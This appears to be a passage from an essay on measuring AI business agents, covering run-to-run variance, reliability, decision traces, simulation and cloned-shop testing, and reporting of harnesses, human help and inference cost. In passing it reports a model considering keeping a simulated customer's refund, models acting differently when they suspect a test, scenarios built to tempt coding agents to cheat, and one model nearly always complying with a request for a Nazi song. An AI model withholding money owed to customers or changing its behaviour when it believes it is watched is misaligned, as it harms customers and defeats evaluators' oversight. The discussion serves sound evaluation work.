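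Business results vary much more. A SWE-bench score averages over 500 separate tasks, so good and bad luck partly cancel out, but a business run is one long sequence in which an early mistake affects everything after it. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished $19,621 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on average, with standard deviations of $66,641 and $47,185. By the formula, confirming a lead of that size would take about 136 runs of each model. Pan and colleagues ran ten, which is more than most business benchmarks do. On those ten, GPT-5.6 Sol may well be the better choice, because it never finished below its starting capital and Gemini did once.

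Pan and colleagues support their ranking by reporting a reliability of 0.944 for the average of ten runs, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between models. A single run has a reliability of 0.626. They also repeatedly split each model's ten runs into random halves, and both halves had the same top three models in 98.7% of splits. This is good evidence that strong models differ from weak ones. But the reliability is high partly because the 15 models range from $20,856 to $188,488, so it's a poor guide to whether the test can distinguish the top two.

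Picking the best results after seeing them makes small samples more misleading. In the hotel simulation, Zhu and Chang took the four buyers who had gained most from a set of market rules, with an average benefit of 229, and ran each case three more times. The average fell to 37.6, and one of the four benefits became a loss. Reporting an agent's best run has a similar effect. If Gemini's results in Business Arena followed a normal distribution, its best of three runs would average about $245,000, or $56,000 more than its true mean. The best-of-three results that Chen and colleagues gave for CEO-Bench, and the best runs reported for RetailBench, therefore make the models look better than they typically are. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen and Opus both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense-claim task, but another Qwen run on the same task scored 0.10.

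Repeated runs in a single market also fail to show how an agent performs when demand changes. Business Arena ran each model ten times in the same simulated world, and AutoVend's runs all shared one world too. If demand for the products an agent favours happens to rise in that world, the agent will do well every time. Its owner needs to know how it does when that demand falls, so the tester should vary the market as well as repeat the run.

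### Tracing money to decisions

Business Arena records what an agent looked up, what it did, and how much money it then made or lost. This record can help an owner work out why an agent lost money, which even a precise average can't show.

The agent buys from 965 supplier offers taken from Alibaba listings and sells against 60 scripted competitors. It has to cover freight and tariffs, and it needs permits to sell certain products in certain countries. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash priced a product for Brazil using the full cost of getting it there and earned a 31.5% margin. On another product, it underestimated delivery costs and made a loss equal to 37% of revenue. The final balance combines the two results, but the trace shows that the agent could price for a route and didn't do so consistently.

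A trace of this kind covers only money that changed hands, so it can't show the profit from a product the agent never considered. Pan and colleagues therefore also estimate what opportunities were available. The leading models bought 7 or 8 different products, compared with 26 to 52 for the programmed strategies. The best program also reinvested faster, using its starting capital about 3.1 times over, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the gap therefore probably came from opportunities the models missed, and fixing their bad prices would recover only part of it.

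It is fair to fault an agent for missing an opportunity only if the agent could have found it. Pan and colleagues checked this by ranking combinations of country and product category using only public information. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.972 with the true, hidden demand, so an agent could have used public information to identify the combinations with high demand.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the simulator rewards the skills it is meant to test, by running programs that used a skill properly, neglected it or misused it. The program that priced sensibly finished with $144,069, compared with $93,806 for one that set very high prices and $35,697 for one that priced close to cost, so pricing skill clearly matters in this market. Supplier relationships hardly matter, since a program that ignored them finished with $105,382, slightly more than one that managed them carefully.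 Reacting well to unexpected incidents earned only about $3,600 more than ignoring them. Pan and colleagues conclude that the simulator consistently rewards competent behaviour, but judging by their figures, a high score reveals little about how an agent treats its suppliers. More benchmarks should publish this kind of check, including unfavourable results.

Tracing also cannot establish that a decision caused the money that followed it. A product might have sold just as well at a higher price. To find out, a tester has to return to the decision and try the alternative. Business Arena can save the state of the market, the agent's files and the exact text in the agent's context window, then restart from that point with a different action or model.

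Pan and colleagues let Qwen 3.8 Max try several continuations and keep the best two at each checkpoint. Choosing every five days led to $108,878, while choosing every day led to $93,111. They take this as direct evidence that a decision's early results can mislead. That is plausible for a business that waits for deliveries, but they describe only one search of each kind. The model's ordinary runs had a standard deviation of about $51,000, so the difference could be due to chance.

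### Simulations and real shops

A tester can restart from a saved moment only in a simulation, where they can also repeat a run and give every model the same market. But the model may realise that it is in a simulation, and this can distort its score in either direction. Claude Fable 5 considered keeping a simulated customer's refund, which would raise its balance, while Fable 5.2's suspicion of set-ups probably lowered its balance. A tester who knows only that a model was suspicious can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

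A real shop avoids most of this problem but provides only one trial. By the formula above, one year without a bankruptcy excludes only failure rates above 95%. Conditions also change during the test, as they did at the Stockholm café. Real deployments are therefore best for discovering problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a manager finding no demand outside opening hours, and are poor for measuring how common those problems are.

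### Copying a live business

Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem". Andon Labs addresses it by copying a live business and continuing from that point in simulation, so it can run the same moment repeatedly with different models. It did this with the radio listener's request for a Nazi marching song, running 25 trials per model. Two models always refused, and one nearly always complied. The original incident couldn't have shown that difference because it involved only one model at one station.

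Petersson reports that copying greatly reduces simulation awareness, and says that a model can't tell it is in a simulation for the first few turns. On stage, he asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a very real store. In his experience, models that suspect a simulation readily say so. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agent may have suspicions it doesn't mention, and the question itself may suggest a test.

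Related work suggests that realistic material makes tests harder for models to recognize. Before releasing new models, OpenAI replays the openings of real conversations with them, and it reports that the realistic context seems to significantly reduce their awareness of being tested. Anthropic gave an AI tester real system prompts, tools and codebases for building scenarios that tempt coding agents to cheat. The share of the tester's transcripts that an AI judge mistook for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When the stakes were very high or the task was implausible, the task itself became the main sign of a test. This may matter less for a shop agent, because real customers make implausible requests too. People usually tried to trick Andon Labs' office machines several times a day.

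The copy becomes less faithful the longer it runs, because simulated customers and suppliers write every new message. The method therefore suits single decisions much better than a year of trading. The 25 trials also all started from one request at one station, so they measure how each model handles that situation, not offensive requests in general. The history came from a Gemini station, so the other models had to continue a past they hadn't written and might have behaved differently in a station they had run from the start.

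Andon Labs could test the copies' accuracy by cloning a shop on Monday, running the clone 25 times through Friday with the same model, and comparing the simulated orders and replies with what the live agent did that week. If the real week regularly fell outside the range of the simulated ones, the copies would not reliably predict what the live agent does.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing the agent's harness. Zhu and Chang first measured how much two market rules improved the combined gains of buyers and sellers, and got +87.4 with their smallest model and +35.0 with the next smallest. But under the rules, sellers had also used a different format for their offers, and buyers had used a different method to choose. When everyone used the same format and method, the effects were +7.2 and −13.9, so the harness differences had produced most of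 the first result and reversed the sign of the second.

The 53% difference between MerchantBench's two harnesses is larger than the gap between many models, so a comparison of models should either give them all the same harness or state that each had the one that suited it best. Either can be fair. Using the same harness better isolates the model, but a buyer who will adapt the harness anyway may care more about each model's best performance.

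Testers can easily hide human help, often unintentionally. Andon Labs says in its 2025 safety report that its agents made no meaningful profit despite regular staff intervention. One agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a $1 million budget, but a human reviewer stopped the email. In another case, customers wanted refunds, which staff had to process by hand, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The agent in charge wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its task list with useless entries. The same agent would have looked much calmer if the staff had responded promptly.

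A report should list each human intervention, with who started it, what the agent was about to do, and what the person did or told it. It should separate paid labour that any business might buy, such as restocking, from judgement, such as a veto or a reminder about profit, because judgement is part of what the test is supposed to measure. With a copy of the environment, a tester could rerun a decision without the help and see how much difference the help made.

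Tests should also report inference cost alongside the score. Petersson's dashboard for the San Francisco shop covers 512 sales up to late June. The average sale brought in $33.58 and used $30.75 worth of tokens, which left $2.83 for goods, wages and rent. The dashboard lists three models that had run the shop by then, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so its results can't be attributed to any one of them. On Vending-Bench 2, subtracting the cost of running the models shrinks GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

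### A minimal test of reliability and transfer

The three-copy experiment proposed earlier can measure reliability as well as transfer if the tester runs each copy enough times. Here, a vending copy, trained only on simulated vending machines, replaces the business copy. The tester then puts all three copies in charge of two businesses that none of them has seen: a vending network with new products and suppliers, and a software company like the one in CEO-Bench.

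The software company is a useful test because it has no stock to manage, its revenue arrives on billing cycles, and mistakes show up later as lost customers. If the vending copy beats the control in the new vending network but not in the software company, it has probably learned more about vending than about running a business. But CEO-Bench's agents work through a Python interface, which could favour the programming copy for reasons unrelated to management. The tester should also offer the same actions as ordinary tool requests and check whether the programming copy keeps any lead.

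Each copy of the agent should run each business in the same 60 randomly generated markets, with the same harness, no human help and a fixed token allowance. Before the runs start, the tester should define what counts as an acceptable run. For example, the business stays solvent, ends with more money than it would have had by doing nothing, pays the refunds it owes and doesn't lie to suppliers. A rule-based program should run the same businesses in the same markets for comparison.

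Because every copy faces the same markets, the tester can compare them market by market, so that a lucky market doesn't favour one copy. Suppose the difference between two copies' final balances varies from market to market with a standard deviation of $5,000. Over 60 markets, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of

2.8 × 5,000 / √60 ≈ $1,800

Sixty runs are enough to detect the $2,000 benefit from programming practice in the earlier example. If a copy never goes bankrupt in those runs, we can also rule out a bankruptcy rate above 5%. When comparing failure rates, 60 runs would probably be enough only for large differences, such as 5% versus 25%. Telling 5% from 15% would take about 140 markets.

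The test needs 360 runs, which would cost about $37,000 at GPT-6 Sol's rate on Vending-Bench 2, plus the cost of training. Outsiders who can't train the copies could still run two finished models through the same markets to measure their reliability, but this wouldn't measure transfer.

The simulated results should also be checked against a real business. The tester could take 20 moments from a live shop's records, such as a large first order, a late employee or an odd but harmless request, and run each copy of the agent five times from each moment. Twenty moments with five trials each are better than one moment with a hundred, because an agent that handles one request well may mishandle the next. People who don't know which copy made each decision should judge the results. If the copy with the highest simulated balance makes the worst decisions in these trials, an owner shouldn't choose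 it because of that balance.
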